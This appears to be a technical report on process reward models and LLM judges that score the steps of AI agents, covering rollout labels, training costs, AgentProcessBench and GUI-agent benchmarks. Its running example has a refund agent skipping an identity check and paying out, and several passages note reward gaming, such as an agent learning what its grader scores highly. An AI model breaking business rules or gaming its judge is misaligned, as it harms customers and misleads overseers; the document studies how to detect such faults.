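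The generative ORM, which did best, still looks at steps, so these results are not a case against doing so. It is prompted to verify the solution step by step, but it was trained without step labels and doesn't score each step separately. Both kinds of ORM also did much worse when the researchers swapped in intermediate steps from other solutions, so they were using the reasoning as well as the answer.

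Lee and colleagues recommend a discriminative PRM when solutions are short, labels are clean and speed matters, and a generative ORM for long solutions or mixed subjects. The generative ORM took about 0.057 seconds per solution, which is over 100 times as long as the discriminative models but still too short for a refund customer to notice. Under that advice, a six-step refund with a written procedure would use the PRM. But the study involved no tools, and it too counted only final answers.

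### The argument in 2026

Training results from 2026 have partly revived the case for step scores. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a small model solved 33.1% of GSM8K's test problems before training, 53.8% after training on outcome rewards and 63.7% after training on step rewards. But when step rewards made up 10% of the weight in a mixture of the two, the model solved only 49.3%, fewer than with outcome rewards alone. This would be odd if step rewards helped steadily, and it suggests that some of the differences are noise. The problems are also the same school mathematics that Uesato and colleagues used, though *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) also reports a gain from step rewards for a data-analysis agent.

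*VeriGate* (2026) takes a middle position. It keeps the outcome check, because a reliable one is hard to game, and adds step scores for detail. This approach depends on a trustworthy outcome check, which the refund workflow has only in part.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) is more critical. It argues that PRMs make the scoring of steps opaque and open to gaming, problems that rule-based rewards had removed from the scoring of outcomes. It proposes instead that a program check each step against a declared specification, which requires no step labels. The shop could guard against its most serious fault in a similar way, by blocking any payment unless the log contains a successful identity check for the same customer. Some steps would still need a judge, because a program can't decide whether a photograph shows a kettle broken in transit.

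How well a judge does may depend on the kind of step. *PRO-Step* (2026) had a stronger model audit the machine-made step labels for an agent that searches for information and answers questions. It measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for steps with only reasoning. Reasoning steps made up a tenth of the audit, so the last figure is rough. Still, the two models agreed least on the steps most like the lines of a mathematical solution, where step labelling began.

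## Labels made by models: what they cost and where they go wrong

People made about 800,000 judgements for PRM800K, and few companies could repeat that for their own workflows. Most later PRMs have learned from labels that models made. A model can label a step by reading it and giving a verdict, or it can continue the task from that step many times and count how often the result is right. Both methods have become cheap. But a good result doesn't prove that the step was correct, and this is a bigger problem than cost, especially for agents.

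### Continuing from every step

The counting method spread through Math-Shepherd, a 2024 paper by Wang, Li and colleagues. To label step *t* of a solution, a model receives the problem and the solution up to and including that step. It writes the rest *K* times, and software compares the *K* final answers with the correct one. Researchers call each continuation a rollout, so the result is a *rollout label*. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, set out the two usual versions:

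$$\hat y_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[a_k = a^*], \qquad \hat y_t^{\text{hard}} = \max_{k}\, \mathbb{1}[a_k = a^*].$$

Here $a_k$ is the final answer of continuation *k*, $a^*$ is the correct answer, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise. The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, and the hard label is 1 if any of them does.

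Suppose a shop takes 25% off a £40 kettle and charges £5 for delivery, so the customer pays £35. A model's solution confuses the discount with the price. With *K* = 8, the labels might look like this:

| Step | In truth | Continuations reaching £35 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of £40 is £10 | Correct | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | Correct |
| So the kettle costs £10 | Wrong | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | Correct |
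| With delivery, the total is £15 | Wrong | 0 of 8 | 0 | Wrong |

The soft label falls sharply at the faulty step, but the hard label marks that step as correct because two continuations correctly treated £10 as the discount and reached the right answer. A PRM trained on the hard labels would learn that the first mistake came one step later than it did.

### 22 billion tokens

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, estimate how much text this takes. For *N* solutions with an average of *S* steps and *R* tokens each, and eight continuations per step, the number of generated tokens is

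$$N \times S \times 8 \times \frac{R}{2}.$$

The calculation halves *R* because a continuation starts, on average, about halfway through the solution. Across roughly a million solutions written by Qwen models, *S* was 8.845 and *R* was 625. Labelling one solution therefore takes about 22,000 tokens, 35 times as many as the solution contains, so labelling a million takes about 22 billion.

This is affordable at current prices. In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash to annotate agent runs. They put the list price of 0.9 million input tokens and 0.2 million output tokens at roughly $0.20. Even if all of that was for output, output tokens cost only about $1 per million, so the continuations for a million solutions would cost at most about $22,000.

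An LLM judge generates much less text. Duan and colleagues had QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, read each solution once, and it wrote an average of 1,920 tokens per solution. The table applies the same $1 rate to a pool of a million solutions.

| Method | Generated tokens | Cost at $1 per million |
|---|---|---|
| Eight continuations per step | 22.1 billion | $22,000 |
| Eight continuations per step and one judge pass | 24.0 billion | $24,000 |
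| One judge pass | 1.9 billion | $1,900 |
| One judge pass on the 53% of solutions a PRM finds uncertain | 1.0 billion | $1,000 |

Token counts somewhat overstate the judge's advantage when the judge is the larger model, because larger models need more computing power per token. If a model with 7 billion parameters writes the continuations and one with 32 billion judges them, the judge's advantage shrinks from about 11 times to about two and a half times. The estimates also leave out the tokens that the models read.

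The last row of the table is Duan and colleagues' own method, a form of *active learning*, in which the model being trained helps to choose its training examples. Their PRM has many output heads on a shared network, and each head predicts the probability that a step is correct. A solution goes to the judge only if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the average prediction is less than 95% confident or the heads' predictions differ by more than a small threshold. In a trial with 100,000 solutions, the PRM did as well with half the labels as an ordinary PRM did with all of them. The method then selected 563,030 solutions for labelling from a pool of 1,061,763, so the judge didn't have to label the other 47%.

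Lightman and colleagues looked for solutions that their PRM wrongly rated highly. Duan and colleagues' filter does nearly the opposite, discarding solutions the PRM is confident about, even when it is wrong. Their control experiment suggests that this did little harm in mathematics: a PRM trained on 256,000 of the selected solutions beat one trained on the same number drawn at random from the whole pool. The filter would be more worrying for the refund agent, because if the PRM had learned to confidently rate runs with missing identity checks as correct, those runs would never reach the judge. Adding a random sample of the confident cases, as the insurance team does in its review rule, would be an inexpensive precaution.

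### Right answers from wrong steps

A rollout label estimates how likely a particular model is to succeed from a given step, which is different from whether the step is correct, and sampling more continuations doesn't remove the difference. Suppose a model recovers from a certain mistake one time in ten. The chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%, so the hard label will mark the faulty step correct more often than not. With 16 continuations the chance rises to 81%. A correct step early in a very hard problem has the same chance of being marked correct if the model solves the problem from there one time in ten. Soft labels don't distinguish the two steps either, because both average 0.1.

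Xie and colleagues used seven Qwen models to produce hard labels for human-labelled solutions from PRM800K's test set. The models' labels matched the human ones only 61% to 67% of the time. Using a bigger model didn't help. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, matched 63% of the time, compared with 66% for the smallest, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion. A plausible reason is that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes after a correct step but is also more likely to reach the right answer after a faulty one.

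PRMs trained on such labels inherit the errors. The usual test is ProcessBench, in which a model must find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on sound ones, so a model can't score well by approving everything. Xie and colleagues trained a PRM on rollout labels for 128,000 solutions. On school-level problems, it found the first error in 33% of faulty solutions and passed 93% of sound ones. On the hardest set, it found the first error in only 13% of faulty solutions and passed only 55% of sound ones.

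Their remedy has two parts. First, an LLM judge reads each successful continuation and counts it as a failure for the step if it succeeded by explicitly correcting that step. In the kettle example, both rescues would count as failures and the second step would score 0 of 8. This raised the labels' agreement with human judgement to between 67% and 71%. Second, the PRM rescores its own training data, replaces any label that is far from its own score, and trains again. This assumes that the label is more likely to be wrong than the score, which is a bold assumption for a model trained on labels of which about three in ten still conflict with human judgement. Even so, the F1 score rose from 30.4 to 44.3 after the first part and to 57.4 after both.

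The Qwen team at Alibaba had reached a similar diagnosis in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (January 2025). According to Duan and colleagues, the team labelled 860,000 solutions twice, once with continuations and once with an LLM judge, and discarded the 40% on which the two disagreed. A PRM trained on the rest scored 73.5. A PRM trained on 860,000 solutions labelled only with continuations scored 28.9, about half the score of one trained on PRM800K's human labels.

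Even a very crude alternative did better than raw rollout labels. *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) labelled every step in a solution right or wrong according to whether the final answer was right. To absorb the errors this creates, its PRM divides its probability between right, wrong and a "buffer" for steps it can't decide. For a step in a successful solution, training rewards the sum of right and buffer. A random switch sometimes removes the buffer, because otherwise the model could put all its probability there and learn nothing. The last step has no buffer and gets extra weight, since it is the most informative about the outcome. The method needs the switch and the extra weight, which together raised F1 from 28.5 to 49.1 in a smaller trial.

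| Source of the step labels | F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|
| Continuations (Qwen team) | 28.9 |
| Continuations (Xie and colleagues) | 30.4 |
| Final outcome copied to every step (Sun and colleagues) | 53.0 |
| People (PRM800K) | 56.5 |
| Continuations, corrected (Xie and colleagues) | 57.4 |
| Continuations and a judge, where they agree (Qwen team) | 73.5 |
| One judge, on uncertain solutions (Duan and colleagues) | 75.0 |

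All seven PRMs are Qwen mathematics models with 7 billion parameters, but they were trained on different solutions, so the labels don't explain every difference in their scores. The variety of problems probably matters too. In Duan and colleagues' trial, training on 100,000 machine-labelled solutions, each to a different problem, gave a score of 67.3. This was well above the score for PRM800K, which has many solutions to each of a much smaller set of problems, but the two datasets also had different labellers. Still, the two best results both used an LLM judge, and QwQ-32B, the judge used for the top result, scored 81.6 by itself.

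A PRM with a low F1 score can also be bad at choosing answers. When Xie and colleagues used their PRMs to choose among eight solutions, the PRM trained on raw rollout labels picked the right answer 71.5% of the time. The model generating the solutions did better with a single attempt and no random sampling (72.7%). The corrected PRM reached 75.9%, but a simple majority vote scored 75.8%.

### Replaying a refund

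The method makes the same errors in business workflows. A skipped identity check rarely changes how a refund ends, so rollout labels would mark the faulty steps as correct. The shop could avoid this by counting a continuation as successful only if the log contains an identity check. But that rule would already be an automatic test for the fault, so the shop would hardly need the continuations to find it.

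In *AgentPro*, Deng, Fan and colleagues (2025) applied rollout labels to agents. They describe the method as Monte Carlo tree search, a technique that explores branching decisions, but their published algorithm starts fresh continuations from each step and gives the step a plus if any of them succeeds. It stops at the first success, which saves a lot of work on good steps. In their example, a household agent has to examine a mug under a desk lamp. Its third step is to open a drawer, which contains a CD. From there, two of three continuations find the lamp and finish the task, while the third is still handling an alarm clock after 50 actions. Opening the drawer achieved nothing, but the step gets a plus, which shows only that the agent could still succeed afterwards.

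Deng and colleagues trained a PRM on these labels and used it to pick training examples for the agent. They report a 6.32% increase in accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. Their tasks suit the method because each has a known correct result and the agent can restart from any point.

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that when actions in a live workflow are irreversible, the agent can't be run repeatedly from the same step to score that step. The paper concludes that step scoring is hardest to build for the agents that most need it.

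The shop would have to run the continuations in a sandbox with a copy of the order system and simulated customers, and the labels would depend on how realistic those customers were. The work grows roughly with the square of the run's length. With eight continuations per step, a run of *S* steps needs about 4*S*(*S* − 1) further steps if each continuation takes as many steps as the original run had left. That is 120 further steps for the refund and 9,800 for a 50-step run, and each may involve a tool call. Someone also has to know the right outcome of every case.

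### Doing without step labels

Several recent methods try to get step scores from outcomes alone. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes one called TIPS, which trains an LLM judge that reads a solution, reasons about it, labels each step and then predicts whether the final answer is right. The judge's reward is 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, so the step labels never affect the reward directly. A judge that checks the steps properly should predict the outcome better, so training should reinforce careful checking.

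In mathematics, training on just 3,200 solutions with known outcomes made a judge with 4 billion parameters much better at finding faults, raising its ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2. That put it ahead of Claude 4.7 Opus (79.3), which had no special training for the task, but behind OpenAI's o1-mini (87.9). The training barely improved the judge's ability to choose among eight solutions, however. It picked a right answer 72.8% of the time before training and 73.3% after.

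Fan and colleagues also derive a lower bound that shows when the method should work. Let *D* be the true outcome, *Y* the true step labels, *Z* the judge's reasoning and *R* what the judge's network has worked out before it starts reasoning. If the judge gets the outcome wrong with probability $P_e$, then

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R).$$

The left side is the amount of information, in bits, that the reasoning contains about which steps are correct. The right side is the uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning, minus a penalty for wrong predictions and the uncertainty that would remain even if the judge knew every step label. Suppose half the solutions are right and the judge can't tell which until it reasons. The initial uncertainty is then 1 bit. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time, the penalty is 0.47 bits. If the remaining uncertainty is 0.1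 bits, the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits about the steps. The judge therefore can't have ignored the steps, though the step labels it prints may still be wrong.

The same calculation gives the shop no such assurance. If 95% of refunds end correctly, uncertainty about the outcome is at most 0.29 bits. A judge that approves every run without reading it is wrong 5% of the time, which carries a penalty of 0.29 bits. Subtracting the penalty from the uncertainty leaves a bound of zero or less, so training could reward a judge that never looks for the identity check.

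TIPS helped less on agent runs. On AgentProcessBench, a benchmark of runs by tool-using agents, it raised the share of runs in which the judge correctly located the first error by only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, to 49% at best. Fan and colleagues attribute this to a looser link between steps and outcomes, since an agent can fail because it left something out or explored unproductively. The method also needs a model that already reasons well. One weaker judge kept getting better at predicting outcomes, but its step labels improved early on and then got worse.

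*iStar*, from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, produces step scores while the agent trains. The agent attempts each task several times, and an outcome checker sorts the attempts into better and worse. A second model, which serves as the PRM, learns to make the actions in the better attempts relatively more probable. The reward for an action is

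$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{PRM}}(a_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t)},$$

where the two probabilities come from the PRM and from the agent before its latest update, and β sets the scale. With β at 1, an action that goes from a probability of 0.2 to 0.3 earns about 0.41, and one that falls to 0.1 loses about 0.69. Training then combines these step rewards with the outcome reward.

The method can learn from outcomes that aren't simply right or wrong. In SOTOPIA, a simulation of social situations in which each character has private goals, Liu and colleagues report that goal completion rose by up to 14% when the agent talked to a copy of itself and by up to 48% when it talked to GPT-4o. GPT-4o also did the grading, so the agent may partly have learned to produce what GPT-4o scores highly. To use the method, the company would need a model whose weights it can train, many attempts per task and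 a way to rank them. Each comparison constrains only the total reward of two runs, so the PRM must learn which steps deserve credit from many comparisons. If refund runs without an identity check end as well as those with one, the PRM can't learn from these comparisons to penalise the missing check.

Oh and colleagues' method, *progress advantage*, avoids training a scorer. It compares existing versions of a model from before and after reinforcement learning, and scores each token by the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they give it. If the later version is optimal for its training objective, this score is proportional to the action's *advantage*, which is how much better it is than the model's average choice in the same situation. Oh and colleagues prove this for environments that respond unpredictably, as customers do, but acknowledge that nobody can readily check whether a public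 model is close to that optimum.

Two models attempted tasks from four agent benchmarks eight times each, and the score was used to choose an attempt. Compared with picking an attempt at random, this raised average success from 33.1% to 38.8% for the smaller model and from 54.7% to 62.1% for the larger. The gains came from the online shopping and airline service benchmarks. On the other two, which test tool use, the chosen attempt did no better than a single attempt without random sampling, and on one it did worse.

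The score can also flag runs that are likely to fail. Oh and colleagues measured this by AUROC, the probability that a successful run scores higher than a failed one, where 0.5 is chance. They compared progress advantage with an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on runs by four agents.

| Customer-service runs | Progress advantage | LLM judge | Agents on which progress advantage did better |
|---|---|---|---|
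| Airline (50 per agent) | 0.72–0.87 | 0.52–0.73 | 3 of 4 |
| Retail (114 per agent) | 0.66–0.72 | 0.66–0.90 | 1 of 4 |

The retail result matters more for the refund shop, and the judge was usually better there. Progress advantage may also look slightly better in these tests than it is, because Oh and colleagues chose the best way of combining token scores for each task. However, they found that it still beat the methods they compared it with when they used one fixed rule.

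The method requires the token probabilities of both versions of the model, so it can't directly score most closed models. A company could instead score its agent's text with a pair of open models. When Oh and colleagues tried this on airline runs by two other agents, the AUROC was 0.75 and 0.73. The choice of earlier version also matters, and developers seldom release the exact one from which reinforcement learning began. In a puzzle game where Oh and colleagues had trained the agent themselves, using the true starting version selected a successful attempt every time, while using a more distantly related model improved on random choice by only 4.1 points.

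### The bill for an LLM judge

An LLM judge can label steps without replaying anything, and it can read the company's procedure. Chen and colleagues give the most detailed account of what this costs for agents. They break each task into conditions, some of which depend on others. For a shopping task, the conditions might be the right product type, size and price. After a run ends, a model reads it once and marks which conditions each step established, broke or repaired. A fixed formula then turns the marks into step rewards.

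For household tasks, the model reads about 7,000 tokens per run and writes between 110 and 1,200. Labelling the 128 runs in a training step costs roughly $0.20, and labelling all 200 steps of training costs $40. At about a sixth of a cent per run, a shop with a thousand refunds a day could label them all for less than $2 if its runs were similar in length. The $40 is probably an overestimate, because in those experiments the model read only the failed runs, and calls fell from about 116 to 14 per step as the agent improved.

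Annotation also added little time. Training steps took 340 to 420 seconds with it and 270 to 400 without, though Chen and colleagues measured this on shared machines and don't treat it as a controlled comparison. The agent's own work took up most of the time. Delays at the provider mattered more than the price of tokens. In an earlier experiment, a step took 1,259 seconds when the annotation service was congested.

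These low figures are for a model that annotates without reasoning first. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues turned reasoning on with a limit of 4,000 tokens, and the model reached the limit before finishing in 17% of runs. A company that wanted more careful labels would have to pay for longer answers.

A company could also train its own small annotator. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a larger one, which removed the charge per call. The small model's step scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the large model's, and the large model's own scores had a correlation of 0.86 when it scored the steps twice. The small model is therefore nearly as consistent with the large model as the large model is with itself, but a mistake that the large model makes every time would also raise both figures.

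## AgentProcessBench: can people and models agree on which steps are wrong

Two models that agree may be making the same mistakes, so testing a step judge requires steps that people have labelled. AgentProcessBench contains 8,509 human-labelled steps from 1,000 runs by tool-using agents. Fan and colleagues released it in March 2026 and presented it that August at KDD, a data-mining conference.

The tasks come from four existing benchmarks, 50 from each. In HotpotQA and GAIA, the agent answers questions by searching for information. BFCL tests tool calls over several turns. τ²-Bench is the closest to the refund shop, since the agent serves simulated customers and has to follow a company's rules. Five models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5, attempted every task.

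### Three labels and a carry-forward rule

A step gets +1 if it is correct and clearly advances the task, which includes noticing and fixing an earlier mistake. It gets 0 if it is reasonable but makes little difference, such as repeating a plan or trying a valid web address that is down. It gets −1 if the agent misreads a tool's output, invents evidence, breaks a business rule or repeats a failed action without changing anything. Fan and colleagues included the 0 label to avoid penalising necessary exploration, since agents often have to try things to find out how a system behaves.

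Under these definitions, breaking a rule is an error even if the run ends well. In one of the benchmark's runs, the agent accepts a user's claim without calling the tool that would have verified it, a fault much like the refund agent's.

After an error, every later step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something the mistake doesn't affect. The payment in the refund run therefore gets a label, which it wouldn't under the PRM800K rule of stopping at the first error. The table shows a short version of that run with the labels people should give it and the labels of two imaginary judges.

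| Step | What the agent did | People | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asked for the order number | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | Repeated the complaint back to the customer | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 3 | Opened the order without an identity check | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | Compared the delivery date with the returns window | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 5 | Paid £40 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 6 | Logged the refund | −1 | −1 | +1 |

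Steps 4 and 6 get −1 only because they rely on step 3. If the agent had gone back after step 4 and verified the customer, the verification would have earned +1, and so would the payment.

Fan and colleagues score judges in two ways. *Step accuracy* is the share of all steps, pooled across runs, on which the judge's label matches the human one. *First-error accuracy* is the share of runs in which the judge and the human labellers give their first −1 on the same step, or neither gives a −1. In the example, both judges match three of the six human labels, for a step accuracy of 50%, but only judge B finds the first error.

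First-error accuracy marks judge A wrong because its flag comes two steps late. In a live check, that flag would still stop the payment, but not the disclosure of the order. Judge B would stop both if the shop halted the agent at the first flag. If the shop checked only the label on the payment step, judge B would let the payment through.

### How often people agree

Two annotators labelled each run independently, agreeing on 89.1% of steps, and then settled their differences by discussion. All the annotators had at least an undergraduate degree in computer science and a year's experience with language models.

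Some of that agreement would happen by chance, because most steps are correct. Kappa, which adjusts for this, was 0.767. It is defined as

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The two published figures imply that $p_e$ is about 0.53. The annotators therefore achieved roughly three-quarters of the agreement that was possible beyond chance, which is good for a task with this much room for interpretation.

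Models could score above 89.1%, the rate at which the two annotators agreed, because Fan and colleagues compare models with the labels settled after discussion, not with one annotator's labels. If every discussion ended with one of the two original labels, each disagreement counts against only one annotator, so the annotators matched the settled labels on about 94.5% of steps on average.

However, Fan and colleagues gave the annotators official solutions and suggested labels from three models (DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet), because pilot studies had shown that GAIA and customer-service runs were especially ambiguous. Such suggestions can cause *anchoring*, where people drift towards an answer they have already seen. To test for this, a separate group relabelled 100 randomly chosen runs without the suggestions, and their labels matched the original ones on 84.06% of steps.

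Fan and colleagues conclude that the suggestions probably made the work easier without introducing much bias. They note that the settled labels agree with each of the three models on only 67% to 72% of steps, which is fair evidence that the annotators didn't just copy the models. But the relabelling test leaves room for more anchoring than they acknowledge. The 84% measures people's agreement with the settled labels, so it should be compared with the estimated 94.5%, not the 89.1%. That makes the gap about ten points instead of five. Some of it may come from mistakes the second group made because they had no help, and some from wrong suggestions that both original annotators accepted. Checking how often each group agreed with the models would help separate the two causes.

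For a company, 84% is probably the more realistic standard, because its own reviewers and an LLM judge would usually start without three sets of suggested labels.

### How often models agree with people

Fan and colleagues tested 20 models and model variants as judges, all with the same prompt. The table gives results for six of them. "Thinking" versions reason at length before they answer.

| Judge | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy | First-error accuracy, customer service |
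|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% | 63.6% |
| Kimi K2.5, thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 72.8% | 59.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 68.5% | 52.0% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4% | 42.1% | 46.8% |

The best judge's 81.6% is close to the 84% that people managed without suggestions, though the human figure comes from only 100 runs. Step accuracy makes weak judges look better than they are, because a judge that approved every step would still score about 63%, going by the benchmark's averages. Llama 3.3 70B and most of the smaller open models scored lower than that.

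Finding the first error is harder, and even the best judge got it wrong in about a third of runs. In the longest quarter of runs from each source, judges' step accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points and their first-error accuracy by 11 to 22. These are the runs in which an early warning would prevent the most further work.

Fan and colleagues examined the best closed and the best open model in detail and found that both gave +1 too often, the open one more so. Neutral steps were the hardest to label, and the judges usually mistook them for correct ones. Whether a search was useful often depends on what the agent later does with the result, but the prompt tells judges to use only the information available at the time. A live check only has to decide whether to stop the agent, so confusing 0 with +1 matters little, while confusing −1 with +1 matters a great deal.

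The judges also received the complete run, which a live checker doesn't have. The prompt included an instruction not to use hindsight, but nothing enforced this. The scores are therefore better evidence about audits of finished runs than about live checks.

In HotpotQA and GAIA, many runs go wrong at the first step, often through a malformed tool call or a poor search plan. In customer service, the first error tends to come later, when the agent breaks a rule or misunderstands a new request. A company that checked only the opening steps would miss many of these later errors. Checking only failed runs would also miss errors, because 8% of the steps in successful customer-service runs were wrong. Those runs averaged 12.6 steps, so they contained about one wrong step each on average.

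The share of correct steps is also a poor way to compare agents. Qwen3-4B completed the fewest tasks of the five models but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it gave up early on hard tasks, before making more mistakes.

A company with labelled runs could train its judge on them. Fan and colleagues trained a judge on 800 of the benchmark's runs, using step accuracy as the reward, and its accuracy on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. Each task has five runs, so unless the split kept each task's runs together, some test tasks also appeared in the training data.

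### Scores for newer models

The 20 judges date from early 2026 or before, and nobody appears to have published AgentProcessBench scores for newer frontier models. The only later results are for small Qwen models, from Fan and colleagues' work on TIPS, the method that trains a judge on outcomes alone. The best model trained with TIPS reached 50.4% first-error accuracy on customer service, well below the leading judges in the table.

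*Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026) gives some idea of how newer models would do, since it used the same three labels and carry-forward rule on other runs. It found that GPT-5.5 agreed with people most, with GPT-5.4 second on step labels. GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were not good enough for detailed step labels.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports less encouraging results. It tested six models as judges, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none was best in every field. On software engineering runs, the two open models found the exact location of the failure only 17.9% and 19.1% of the time, and the closed models did as poorly. Within each field, the judges did worst on the longest runs.

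Detecting that a run contained an error was much easier. Judges reached an F1 score of about 70% on software engineering runs and 88% on equally long runs of work in a computer terminal. A company could use such a judge to pick runs for a person to examine, even if it can't rely on the judge to identify the faulty step. But every judge in the study flagged either too many runs or too few, so the company would first have to find out which of these errors its own judge tends to make.

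### Choosing among attempts on GAIA

Step labels may still help choose among attempts, since a judge can mark the wrong step as the error and still rank the attempts correctly. Fan and colleagues tested this on GAIA with eight attempts per question. The simplest method takes the first attempt the judge considers successful. Two other methods ignore that verdict. One takes the attempt with the most +1 steps, and the other takes the attempt with the highest share of them. A combined method keeps the attempts judged successful and uses step labels to choose between them.

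| Judge | Outcome alone | Outcome, then steps | Highest share of +1 steps | Most +1 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 37.7% | 43.4% | 47.2% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 35.9% | 50.9% | 49.1% | 45.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 49.1% | 45.3% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 56.6% | 64.2% | 54.7% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.6% | 58.5% | 54.7% | 49.1% |

A majority vote scored 49.1%. A perfect selector, which picks a right answer whenever one of the eight attempts has it, would have scored 77.4%. The combined method improved on the outcome verdict for all five judges. Its best result, 64.2% with DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode, closes a little over a third of the gap between that judge's outcome verdicts and perfect selection.

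Step labels alone did worse than the outcome verdict for the three better judges. Counting +1 steps did particularly badly, perhaps because it favours long attempts over efficient ones. The two Qwen judges did better with step labels than with their outcome verdicts, but those verdicts were so poor that a majority vote would have beaten them easily.

The sample is small, probably 53 questions, since every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/53. The rise from 56.6% to 64.2% would then be 34 right answers instead of 30. Even if the combined method gained four questions and lost none, chance alone would produce a split that one-sided about one time in eight. The improvement across all five judges is better evidence, though they were probably judging the same attempts. The outcome method is also easy to beat because it doesn't try to choose between runs that the judge considers successful,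 so some of the gain may come from having any sensible tie-breaker.

Fan and colleagues then repeated the combined method with judges that assessed each step independently, without carrying errors forward. DeepSeek-V3.2's score in thinking mode fell from 64.2% to 50.9%, and Gemini's fell from 58.5% to 52.8%, both lower than with outcome verdicts alone. But DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking improved from 49.1% to 52.8%. Fan and colleagues suggest that carrying errors forward helps only if the judge can recognise which later steps an error affects. If a judge wrongly flags an early step, carrying that error forward would spread the mistake over the rest of the run. This explanation is plausible but not well tested, because the improvement amounts to about two questions.

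### How false alarms add up

A judge that rarely flags a good step can still interrupt a large share of good runs. Suppose a checker wrongly flags 5% of good steps, and its errors are independent. For a faultless run of 12.6 steps, the average length of a successful customer-service run in AgentProcessBench, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{12.6} \approx 0.48.$$

Nearly half of such runs would stop because of a false alarm. The six-step refund would have a 26% chance of doing so. To keep false alarms to 5% of the longer runs, the checker could wrongly flag only about 0.4% of good steps.

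Suppose the shop handles 1,000 refunds a day and 100 of them are faulty. If the checker catches 80 of those and raises false alarms on 26% of the 900 sound refunds, a reviewer receives 314 cases, of which only about one in four is faulty. Reviewers who see that many false alarms may start approving cases without reading them.

In practice, a checker's false alarms are unlikely to be independent. If it misapplies one rule, they will be concentrated in runs where that rule applies, so fewer runs will be affected. In the extreme case, where it flags every step of some runs and no steps of the others, only 5% of runs would be affected. A company should therefore measure false alarms per run as well as per step.

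The shop could also run the same checker only when the agent opens an order or pays money. About 10% of faultless refunds would then raise a false alarm.

### Steps on a screen

AgentProcessBench covers only agents that work through text. Many business systems have no convenient way for other software to connect to them, so a company may want an agent that clicks and types as a person would. The judge then has to work out from screenshots what each click did.

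*CUARewardBench* (2025) contains labels for 346 key actions by such agents, 182 good and 164 bad. Its annotators looked for good actions that weren't obvious and bad ones that seemed reasonable. They mostly left out redundant actions because those, like neutral steps in AgentProcessBench, are hard to identify reliably. An action counts as good if it makes success more likely, so a skipped identity check may not count as an error, as with rollout labels.

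*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labels every step instead. Its benchmark, CUAStepBench, has 5,634 steps in 278 runs, and only about 500 of the steps are wrong. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) has more detailed labels, which record each step's subgoal, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. For agents that call tools, *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues) avoids long runs by turning them into separate single-step cases.

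A judge can score well on one of these benchmarks and poorly on another. Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, built a scorer that divides a run into subgoals and judges each action using the later actions in its group. On CUARewardBench, it judged 81.2% of the actions correctly, compared with 77.7% for GPT-5. On CUAStepBench, it found 57% of the wrong steps, but only 31% of the steps it flagged were wrong. Nearly half of the actions in CUARewardBench are bad, while only about one step in eleven is wrong in CUAStepBench, so a judge has far more chances there to flag a good step by mistake.

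These figures imply that the scorer wrongly flags about 12% of good steps. The most accurate version of Wan and colleagues' judge wrongly flags about 4%, but it finds only 43% of the errors. CUAStepBench runs average 20 steps. If false alarms were independent, the scorer would raise at least one in more than 90% of faultless 20-step runs, and the judge in about 60%. Both should do better on routine work, because the benchmark concentrates on cases where an earlier version of the judge gave uncertain results. People find these cases hard too. An independent expert who judged whole runs without seeing the labels matched the final verdicts 80.9% of the time.

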